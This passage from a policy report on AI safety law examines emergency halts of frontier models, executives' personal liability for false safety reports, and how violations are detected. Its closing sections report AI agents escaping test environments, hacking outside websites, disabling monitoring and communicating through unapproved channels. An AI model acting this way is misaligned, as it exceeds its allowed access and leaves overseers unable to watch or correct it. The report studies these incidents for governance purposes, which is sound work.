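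The Garante's order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek had a different outcome. On 28 January 2025, the authority asked DeepSeek for information about its use of personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the order could not stop people from using copies of the model they had already downloaded.

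The orders suggest that a restriction can change a company's conduct quickly if the company wants to stay in the market and knows what it must do to return. They are weaker evidence about restrictions aimed at catastrophic risk, because the Garante enforces privacy law and did not have to judge what the models could do.

The Federal Trade Commission has required companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app company it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models it had developed with those users' photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar requirement in 2023, along with a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

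Deletion prevents a company from keeping the benefit of data it should not have used. A frontier developer could lose a model that cost $500 million to train, far more than California's $1 million penalty. But the FTC based its deletion orders on how companies had obtained or used data, so it would not have that basis for ordering a developer to delete a dangerous model trained on lawful data. The developer could also train a similar model after a deletion, because its staff would still know how.

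The closest precedent for halting a frontier model on safety grounds came in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department told the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to it and to another model, Claude Mythos 5. The department acted under export control rules and cited national security, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that the government had learned people could get around Fable 5's safeguards.

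Anthropic could not easily tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended access for everyone. The company disagreed with the decision, as Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* noted. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

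The episode shows that a government can stop a frontier model within days. But export law is poorly suited to the danger, because a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon works just as well for an American user. The German broadcaster DW pointed out that American export controls had until then mainly targeted chips and hardware.

The FRONTIER Act would bar the government from using other laws to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to present a restriction as being about foreign access. Even if the Act had governed the June order, its court review might not have helped Anthropic, because a provisional order can last 45 days before a judge reviews it and the controls lasted 18.

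### The cost to users and the risk of error

An order to stop deployment can suddenly take away a model that people rely on for their work. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers there. Their first paper, which covered more than 8,000 users of the coding site GitHub, found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. It also found that more people used tools to get around internet blocks. A later paper, which covered over 36,000 users, found more mixed effects. Less experienced programmers briefly did better without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks.

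Companies relied on AI for much more in 2026 than in 2023, so these results probably understate the effects of a sudden halt now. A hospital or bank with a model built into its systems might need weeks to replace it. The Kill Switch Act would require a developer to notify users of an order where practicable. It would also direct the government to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether developers should be able to move users to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

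A mistaken order also costs less if it is narrow. Suppose the attack in the invented case would cause $100 billion of harm. A 2% chance over a year is about 0.25% over 45 days, so removing the danger for 45 days prevents an expected $250 million of harm. Halting all sales for that period would cost $2.5 billion in revenue, ten times the harm prevented. A filter on biology questions that removed the same danger but affected only 1% of sales would cost $25 million, a tenth of the harm prevented. Lost sales are only a rough measure of the cost to society, but the gap is large.

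On these figures, the filter is worth imposing if the yearly chance of an attack is above 0.2%, while a full halt is worth imposing only if the chance is above 20%. A regulator that can't tell whether the chance is 1% or 10% should therefore choose the filter. A full halt makes sense if no narrower measure works or if the possible harm is much greater. If an attack could cause $10 trillion of harm, a yearly chance of 0.2% would justify a full halt.

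An order can only be as narrow as the developer's systems allow. The June order covered foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. Regulators could avoid some of this by requiring developers to build identity checks and separate controls for risky subjects before an emergency.

### Political misuse

An official who can halt a model for safety can also threaten to halt it for other reasons. In early 2026 the Defense Department declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain during a dispute over limits on the military's use of Claude. Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March. According to Fortune (2026), she wrote that the department could simply have stopped using Claude, and that the measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic". MeriTalk reported that a federal appeals court in Washington, hearing a separate case, declined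 to halt the department's restrictions.

The Pentagon's measures show why developers might distrust a power that rests with a political appointee, although those measures were not safety orders. The FRONTIER Act has some protections against misuse. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, send every order to Congress within three days, and lift an order once the danger had passed.

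The bill is weaker on technical evidence. Before making the finding for a final order, the secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the Commerce Department has already published methods for one, so a secretary who published no methods would not need an assessment. The secretary must also consult the department's new AI security chief but can ignore the advice. Congress could fix this by requiring an assessment for every final order, while still allowing a short provisional order without one.

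A politician can also misuse the power by failing to use it when it's needed. Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, nothing happens unless the Commerce Department acts. Involving a judge protects developers from an unjustified halt, but it doesn't help the public if officials never ask for a halt.

### Models that are not on sale

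A ban on selling a model does not stop its developer from using it internally. The Hugging Face attack came from agents in an OpenAI test, so an order that only took OpenAI's products off the market would not have prevented it. The developer can also still get part of the model's benefit by using it to write code and speed up research.

Article 93 allows the Commission to restrict a model's "making available on the market", which SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market as part of a commercial activity. This power does not cover a model that a company runs only in its own laboratory, because the company is not supplying it to anyone. The Commission might be able to ask for measures that reduce the risk from internal use, such as better isolation of test systems, but that would require an evaluation and a serious concern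 about a systemic risk in the EU. If the company had never offered the model in Europe, it could argue that the Act did not apply to the model at all.

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary suspend a model's internal use and development as well as its deployment. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not escape it by making a close copy. This makes the power much more intrusive than a limit on deployment alone. Suspending development could stop safety researchers from studying the fault that prompted the order, unless the secretary exempted particular people or purposes, as the bill allows.

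According to DW, the New York Times noted that the June export control order could keep Anthropic's own employees in allied countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom from using the models it covered. The order did not stop American employees from using them.

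## The case for holding executives personally liable

When a regulator fines a developer or takes its model off the market, the shareholders bear most of the cost. If the executive in the worked example owned 1% of the company, a $600 million fine would cost her about $6 million through her shares, far less than her $20 million bonus for the early launch.

The argument for personal liability is strongest when an executive misleads people about a model. Somebody decides what a safety report will say, whereas a fault in the model can result from hundreds of small decisions by people trying to do their jobs well. State enforcers know little about an unreleased model beyond what its developer tells them, so if the report is false, they may not learn of the danger in time to act. Supporters of personal liability want the person who decided to mislead them to be held liable, so that she can't leave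 the company to pay the penalty.

Personal liability would also matter at a laboratory with no sales. Wealthy investors could easily pay the laboratory's fine, but its founder would have to serve any prison sentence personally. If an executive is fined, the law can stop the company from paying. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, forbids financial firms to pay the fines it imposes on their managers.

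Liability may also help staff who object. A head of safety who thinks a report is misleading has a stronger argument if prosecutors could charge the chief executive for signing it.

### What it means to misrepresent a model

A developer misrepresents a model's capabilities when it leads people to believe something materially false about what the model can do or how dangerous it is. A falsehood is material if it is important enough to affect a reasonable person's decision, such as whether to buy or restrict the model.

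A developer may understate a dangerous capability to a regulator so that it can release a model quickly, or overstate the model's performance or safety to attract investors and customers. It could even do both at once, telling investors that the model does the work of an expert chemist and telling a regulator that it offers little more than a search engine. An investigator who obtained both statements would have good evidence that one of them was false.

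An executive's liability usually depends on what she knew. Suppose a safety framework promises stronger safeguards for any model that solves more than 20% of a set of virology problems. The chief executive then approves a safety report that puts a new model below this threshold.

In the simplest case, the executive lies. The model solved 23 of the testers' 50 problems, or 46%, and she saw that result before she approved the report.

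A reckless statement involves less knowledge than a knowingly false one. In this example, the testers examined an early version of the model, which solved eight problems, or 16%. Training then continued for two months, and the head of testing warned the executive that the final version was probably much better. She approved the report without asking for a new test. She knew there was a serious risk that the report was false, although she didn't know that it was.

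She could also make an honest error. The testers examined the final version with the best methods they had, and it solved eight problems. After release, outside researchers found a way of wording the questions that raised the score to 40%. The report was wrong about the model, although everyone had been careful.

In the last case, an omission, the report accurately gives the model's score of 16% with its safety filters on, but leaves out the 46% it scored with them off. Anyone who stole the weights could use the more dangerous, unfiltered version. American securities law treats a half-truth like this as misleading, but a company that says nothing about a subject usually commits no fraud unless it has a duty to speak. The Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). The state AI laws create a duty to speak by requiring large developers to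 publish summaries of their risk assessments, but a developer can easily leave an awkward result out of a summary.

### Officer certification

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom for which senior executives blamed their subordinates. The Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign personal statements with each annual and quarterly report.

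Section 302 requires executives to certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts are fair. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures that bring important information to them. They must state that they have evaluated these controls and told the auditors about any serious weaknesses in them or any fraud by people who help run them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, enforces section 302 through civil cases.

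Section 906 adds a criminal penalty. Prosecutors must prove that the report did not meet the legal requirements and that the officer knew this when she certified it. She then faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if she acted wilfully.

An officer who lied in a similar certificate about a model would clearly be guilty, but one who was only reckless would probably not be, because section 906 requires knowledge. Courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, that this requires someone to believe a fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive might meet that standard if she cancelled a test because she feared the result, but not if she merely forgot to order it.

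Under Section 304, if misconduct forces a listed company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay bonuses and profits from share sales for the 12 months after the false report. The SEC doesn't have to show that the misconduct was theirs. A similar rule for safety reports could make the executive in the worked example repay her $20 million bonus even if nobody could prove that she had lied.

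Some frontier developers may soon be subject to Sarbanes-Oxley itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic is preparing to list its shares. Its top officers would then have to certify its financial reports, so a false safety report would matter under the Act only if it made those reports misleading.

### The responsible corporate officer

American food and drug law goes much further. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rats in the company's Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and written to Park about them. When they returned a few months later, conditions were better but there were still signs of rodents. Park said he had asked subordinates to deal with the problem and trusted them to do so.

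Under *Park*, prosecutors have to prove that a violation occurred and that the executive's position gave her the responsibility and authority to prevent it or correct it promptly. They don't have to prove that she intended the violation or even knew about it. Her main defence is that she was powerless to prevent it. The Court reasoned that people who choose to run businesses that affect public health can be held to a demanding standard of care. The offence is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison, and Park paid a fine of $250.

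If legislators made it an offence to file an inaccurate safety report and applied this doctrine, all four versions of the chief executive could be guilty. That includes the one whose testers had done everything right, unless a court accepted that nobody could have found the higher score.

A warehouse is therefore a poor comparison for a model's capabilities. Park could have found out whether the warehouse still had rats, and pest controllers knew how to get rid of them. No test can establish the most a frontier model can do. The doctrine would better suit duties that a competent company can always meet, such as reporting an incident on time or running a test it promised to run.

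### Duties assigned to named managers

British financial regulators decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager needs the regulator's approval and has a written statement of her responsibilities. To penalize her when the firm breaks a rule, the regulator must prove that the violation fell within her area and that she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken to avoid it. It need not prove that she knew about it. The usual sanctions are a fine or a ban from the industry. Parliament considered making managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

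At a frontier developer, one executive might be responsible for dangerous-capability tests, another for protecting the weights and another for reporting incidents. A careful chief executive would not be liable, but one who ignored a warning that a test was out of date would risk being held liable, because asking for a new test was an obvious reasonable step.

The UK's Online Safety Act (2023) applies a narrower version to social media, search engines and other internet services. When the communications regulator, Ofcom, demands information from a company, it can require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to make sure it complies. If the company then commits an offence by ignoring the demand or giving false information, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it also commits an offence. Some of these offences carry up to two years in prison.

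This design would suit the European Commission's requests for information about models. The person who writes or approves a false answer faces no penalty under the AI Act. Naming a manager in each request would be a small change, but European legislators would have to create the personal penalty or leave member states to do so under their own criminal law.

### Fraud and false statements

Executives are already liable under general law for some lies about AI. For securities fraud, the SEC must usually prove that a person made a materially misleading statement to investors and either intended to deceive them or was reckless. In some civil cases, negligence is enough. These rules cover private companies that raise money from investors, as well as listed ones.

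In March 2024 two investment advisers that had exaggerated their use of AI, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle with the SEC. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, who had raised more than $42 million and told investors that the app used AI to complete purchases. Prosecutors allege that its automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in other countries did the work by hand.

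Cases like Saniger's depend on whether software or people completed the purchases, which records can show. A claim that a model is safe is harder to disprove because it involves a judgment about risk. So the SEC's past cases suggest that executives can face charges for falsely claiming a capability, but they offer little evidence of how a court would treat an executive who played down a danger.

Federal law also makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully lie to the US government about a matter within its jurisdiction. The law applies to individuals and covers voluntary statements. An executive who lied to federal officials about a test result in one of the voluntary pre-release reviews could therefore face prosecution. The law doesn't cover a false report to a state agency.

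Consumer protection law can also reach executives. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, notes that Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman rests partly on the theory that the company overstated how safe or accurate its product was. The state also wants a court to stop OpenAI from advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable. To hold Altman liable under this kind of law, a state generally has to show that he took part in the deception, or knew about it and had the authority to stop it.

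The table applies the four designs to the invented safety report, on the assumption that each of them covered such reports.

| Design | What the enforcer must prove about the executive | Lie | Reckless statement | Honest error | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer certification, as in section 906 | She knew that what she certified was false | Liable | Usually not liable | Not liable | Liable if she knew the report was misleading |
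| Responsible corporate officer | She had the authority to prevent the violation | Liable | Liable | Liable unless prevention was impossible | Liable |
| Assigned duties, as in the Senior Managers Regime | She did not take reasonable steps in her own area | Liable | Liable | Not liable | Liable if reasonable checks would have revealed it |
| Securities fraud | She meant to deceive investors or was reckless | Liable | Liable | Not liable | Liable if she knew it would mislead, or was reckless |

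### SB 53 and the perjury clause in SB 1047

Under SB 53, good faith excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk only if the statement was also reasonable. The chief executive who ignored the warning may have sincerely believed the report, but her belief wasn't reasonable, so the exception would not protect her company. It would cover the company whose testers had done careful work. On this point, SB 53 sensibly distinguishes recklessness from honest error.

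The penalties SB 53 sets for crossing that line are small, though. For the lie about the virology score, a large developer would owe at most $1 million under the law, and its chief executive would owe nothing. A company that exaggerated its model's skill at medical diagnosis would fall outside the rule, but could face claims under consumer protection and securities law.

An early version of SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, went further. It would have required developers to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they had complied with it. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign. In California, perjury means wilfully stating something material that you know to be false, and it carries up to four years in prison.

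The clause punished false certificates, so some opponents, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, were wrong to claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people would misuse their models. They did have a point about careless certificates, because California's perjury law treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood. An executive who certified without qualification the score of a version nobody had tested might have been at risk, although an honest belief that a statement is true is normally a defence.

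State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, removed the perjury clause in August 2024 and left only civil penalties. The final text still required a senior officer's signature. Without a personal penalty, a signature identifies whom to question, but the company pays if the statement is false.

### New York's named officers

New York also dropped a provision about individuals. According to Mondaq, the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 required each developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The amendment published by the New York State Senate replaced that article. The new article's list of subjects, taken from California, covers internal governance but doesn't require a developer to name anyone. The old requirement carried no personal penalty, but it would have identified people to whom legislators could later assign duties,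 as the UK does for bank managers.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0 at the end of October 2026, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). PYMNTS reported that a senior officer would have to certify the developer's filings. The bill would fine developers, and neither account mentions a separate penalty for the officer.

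An executive might still face a criminal charge under general law. New York already makes it a crime to knowingly file a document containing a false statement with a public office, and the maximum sentence is four years if the person intends to defraud the state. This could cover a false filing under the current RAISE Act, but prosecutors would first have to work out who at the company knew what. If an executive had to certify the filing, prosecutors would have a named person who had claimed to know whether it was accurate.

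Some filings would be easier to certify than others. In the quarterly reports on automated research, companies might disagree about whether to count work as automated when a model writes the code for an experiment that a researcher designed. An officer can safely certify the amount of automated work only if DIGIT, the state's AI office, defines how to count it. The bill would also give companies 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk, which leaves an officer little time to check a report before risking prison by certifying it. A sensible rule would let her certify what the company knew at the time and correct the report later.

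Certificates would be more useful alongside the work of the bill's state-licensed examiners, who would assess a company's safety practices and its claims about risk. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that independent experts need the same technical background as company researchers to judge those claims critically. If an examiner's results contradicted a certificate, the officer would have to explain why.

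### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a different kind of bill on 1 October 2026. Their AI Agent Accountability Act covers hacking by AI agents, whether or not anyone lied about a model. According to MeriTalk, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, would apply to companies or people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to block violations.

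The bill responds to a gap in hacking laws, which generally punish people who meant to break in. Dickinson Wright notes that intent is hard to prove against a company that had no idea what its agent was doing. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a similar point at a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, meaning liable for harm even if they weren't at fault. That would make it easier to win damages from a company, but it would not by itself make executives personally liable.

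The two sponsors describe the bill's targets differently. Murphy said it would force the heads of large AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time". In an article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley wrote of making "the corporations liable for the actions of their agents". His news release, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to "AI agent operators and developers".

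None of these descriptions includes a provision that makes executives liable because of their position. A company can't go to prison, so Murphy's threat needs another legal basis. The word "developer" might cover individuals as well as companies, depending on how the bill defines it. Prosecutors could also use the general federal rule that anyone who helps or causes someone else to commit a crime is guilty of it too. They would have to prove the executive's own part in the offence and, normally, her intent. As its sponsors describe it, the Act clearly covers companies, and any executive would be liable for what she personally did or failed to do. Congress would need to add explicit wording if it wanted the *Park* rule.

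The phrase "reason to know" partly addresses the worry that penalties discourage testing. A developer can't protect itself by skipping a test, because a court can ask what a competent test would have revealed. But a company that tests carefully and reports a bad result still gives prosecutors evidence against it. The bill would work better if reporting the danger counted in the developer's favour when a court judged whether its safeguards were reasonable.

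The clearest threat to executives is the bill to ban artificial superintelligence that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers who recklessly violated it could spend up to 20 years in prison. Since the ban would be permanent, this penalty is for building or distributing forbidden systems. An executive who misled people about a lawful model would face it only if she also broke one of the bill's other rules.

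### Uncertain results, scattered knowledge and careful wording

A test score is only an estimate of what a model can do. If a model solves eight of 50 problems, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on problems of that kind runs from about 8% to 29%, which includes the 20% threshold. A different test, or more time for the model to think, might also change the score. An executive could certify without much fear that the model scored 16% on this test, but she would be guessing if the law made her certify that the model was below the danger threshold.

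Large companies also spread knowledge across many people. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If the company had told a regulator in June that its agents were staying inside their test environments, the statement would have been false, but possibly no executive would have known that.

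Some American courts add together what different employees know and treat the company as knowing all of it, as a federal appeals court did in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), but they do not do this for an individual. It would therefore be hard to hold any individual liable for fraud in the imagined case. The British approach works better, because a regulator could ask whether the manager in charge of testing had set up a reasonable way for engineers to report strange traffic and for someone to investigate it.

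An executive can also protect herself by saying as little as possible. She might sign a statement that the company "believes the model's risks are acceptable", which is hard to prove false. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the Supreme Court held that even an honest opinion can mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. For example, a company that declares its conduct lawful without asking a lawyer may mislead investors, who would expect it to have asked. By the same reasoning, an executive who says she "believes" a model is safe implies that somebody has tested it properly. But this helps only against statements with no real basis, and a company can usually find some test that supports its opinion.

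### Certifying how the company reached its answer

Supporters can meet many of these objections by having the executive certify facts about the testing rather than the safety of the model. She could certify that the testers examined the version the company released, and that the report includes every result from the tests the framework required, the known limits of those tests, and any written objection from the safety team. She can find out these facts before she signs, and a court can check them afterwards.

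In the invented cases, this certificate would catch the lie because the report left out the score of 46%. It would catch the omission for the same reason, provided the framework required a test without filters. The reckless executive could not truthfully certify that the final version had been through the test, and she would have to include the head of testing's warning. The careful executive could sign with confidence, even though outside researchers later proved her company wrong.

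The chief executive could deal with scattered knowledge by requiring each team leader to sign a similar statement about that team's work. Companies often do this before they certify their accounts. These statements give the chief executive a basis for her own certificate and give engineers who have seen something odd a specific occasion to mention it.

The weakness of certifying a process is that a developer can follow a bad process perfectly. If its framework requires asking the model five easy questions, its chief executive can honestly certify that the model answered none of them dangerously. The state laws let developers choose their own tests, so certification would need minimum standards or outside examiners who could reject weak tests.

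To protect people who make mistakes in good faith, Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record each important decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, and who decided. If something serious goes wrong, a public review would judge the decision rather than its outcome, by checking whether the person in charge had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered any warning in writing. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that judging people by results encourages the wrong kind of caution, as when a surgeon keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

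Judging executives by their written reasons for rejecting safety warnings would be fairer than relying on a jury's view after a disaster. A large safety team might write 200 warnings in a year, most of which turn out to be unimportant. If one of the others leads to an accident, it will look damning in court, even though the chief executive had no easy way to pick it out in advance. A written reason for rejecting it would give her a defence. But the defence has to depend on the quality of the reason, or executives will have their lawyers write a routine refusal for every warning.

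A developer might also choose a junior employee to sign and take the blame. SB 1047 guarded against this by requiring the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign, and British regulators can refuse to approve a senior manager who isn't fit for the job. Rosenbacke and colleagues would choose someone senior enough for the name to be meaningful, and would not let the company replace that person to erase the record of who was responsible. They also caution against blaming one named person for a failure of the whole institution. The company should therefore remain liable alongside the officer, especially if it gave her responsibility for a model's safety but no authority to delay its release.

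## Can violations be detected?

Anyone can check whether a developer has published its safety framework. A missing incident report is much harder to spot, because outsiders won't know about the incident unless it surfaces some other way. If a developer skips a promised test, or gives an unreleased model too much freedom on the company's network, usually only its staff can know.

Outsiders can therefore check most easily whether a company has published its documents. The next easiest duty to check is keeping those documents consistent with each other, followed by reporting incidents and telling the truth about test results. Running the tests, guarding the weights and controlling internal models are the hardest to check, and these are mostly the duties that are dangerous to breach. The EU's AI Office easily found more than 30 companies without a detailed summary of their training data, because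 anyone can check whether a summary is online. It has no comparable way to list the companies that cut a biology test short. Because the chance of a penalty differs between duties, a fine large enough to get documents published may have no effect on testing.

### The allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53

An early accusation under SB 53 rested largely on public documents. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). As the group read the framework, a model at that level needs special safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI did not appear to have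 put them in place before the release.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards are necessary only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It based this on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

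Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that he didn't find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks without help, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Press accounts of Attorney General Rob Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI, including Xinhua's, don't mention any claim about GPT-5.3-Codex.

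A small watchdog group could spot this possible breach by reading for a few days. Proving it would require the autonomy results and the records of OpenAI's internal discussion, and a court would still have to decide what the framework meant. Vague wording therefore protects a developer by making a breach harder to notice and to prove.

### Formal demands for information

A request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act is the cheapest way for the European Commission to get information from inside a company. Public money pays for Commission staff to write the questions and read the answers, while the developer pays for the lawyers and engineers who prepare the answers. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information sought and set a deadline. The Commission can use a request to obtain test results, logs and contracts with outside evaluators.

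The Commission can't use a request to learn something the company doesn't know, and it needs a rough idea of what to ask for. The threat of a fine helps deter misleading answers, but the Commission can catch a false answer only if it has another source to compare it with.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in dealings with the office, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August is probably wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by 26 August. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties.

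All the companies replied. On 9 November Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the office was still analysing the answers. She also said it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions on 6 November, about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the office asked how many incidents had occurred, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices.

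Eleven weeks after its first requests, the Commission could not say how many incidents there had been. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission could also open investigations.

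In the United States, attorneys general use subpoenas for the same purpose. Bonta served one on OpenAI on 30 September and sued 47 days later. He alleges that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents, or about a third. States can also write to a company, as when the Iowa Attorney General's Office led 15 states in demanding an account of the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI. Without a subpoena, however, they depend on the company's willingness to answer.

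### The Commission's own evaluations

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model instead of relying on what the developer says about it. In 2025 the Commission opened a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, including evaluations. European taxpayers pay for this work, and the developer pays to provide access.

An evaluation shows what a model can do on the day of the test, with the methods the evaluators use. If they get expert-level help with a pathogen from a model whose developer reported that it couldn't provide any, they have strong evidence that the report was wrong. They don't yet know whether the developer lied, tested carelessly or missed something that was hard to find. Failing to find a dangerous capability is weaker evidence, because better methods might have uncovered it. Evaluators also need dated records to check whether the developer ran a particular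 test on a given date, because they can't tell that from the model.

The office's scientific panel of independent experts can help it choose which models to test. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk in the EU, or that a provider has not declared a model that belongs in the systemic-risk category. It can also ask the Commission to request information on its behalf. The panel's members know the research well and may notice a worrying result before officials do, but they have no inspectors inside the laboratories, so they could miss a secret internal model as easily as anyone else could.

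Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to the AI Office under Article 89 if they think the model's provider has broken the rules. Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint can lead to an inquiry. These companies may notice that the model's behaviour doesn't match its documentation, but they see only the finished model and may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on.

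### Incident reports and the agents that got out

Incident reports cost the state very little because the developer investigates, and they are the only routine source of information about what goes wrong inside a laboratory. But the deadlines, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, start only when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI took until July to understand the strange network traffic of May 2026, and a company with poor monitoring can fail to notice an incident at all, so that the deadline never starts.

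Several escapes became public in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack gives the most precise dates. Anadolu Agency reported that the Anthropic incidents dated back to April. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official who said that both companies had informed the Commission before going public. The information about the American government websites comes from CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. For the Australian and Google incidents, the table gives only a date by which they were public.

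| Outside systems, and whose agents | When it happened | Who noticed | When the developer knew | When authorities knew | When the public knew | Start to the developer's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack first | 20 July | 20 or 21 July (EU) | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 10 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic announced it | By 30 July | By 30 July (EU) | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
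| Websites of the SEC and the US Census Bureau (OpenAI) | Summer | OpenAI, in a review of its models' activity | By late September | By late September | Late September | Unclear |
| Australian government websites, including the Medicare health insurance portal (OpenAI) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By 16 November (California) | By 16 November | Unclear |
| Three companies (Google) | Unclear | Unclear | By 9 October | By 9 October (EU) | By 9 October | Unclear |

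In the best-documented case, the victim went public four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of finding out, so the delay came from ignorance rather than concealment. If an agent reads a poorly protected server and leaves no trace, nobody outside the company has a reason to complain, and the incident may never appear in a table like this one.

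Incident reports depend on the developer's own monitoring logs, and that monitoring can also fail. In his complaint, Bonta notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI has also described agents that "collaborate through unapproved channels", the Los Angeles Times reports.

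It isn't clear that the law required a report of any of these escapes. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the escapes probably don't meet California's definition of loss of control. The state's separate provision on deception doesn't require an injury. Of everything OpenAI has disclosed, the agents that disabled monitoring come closest to meeting that provision. The reporting duties in New York and Illinois don't begin until 2027.

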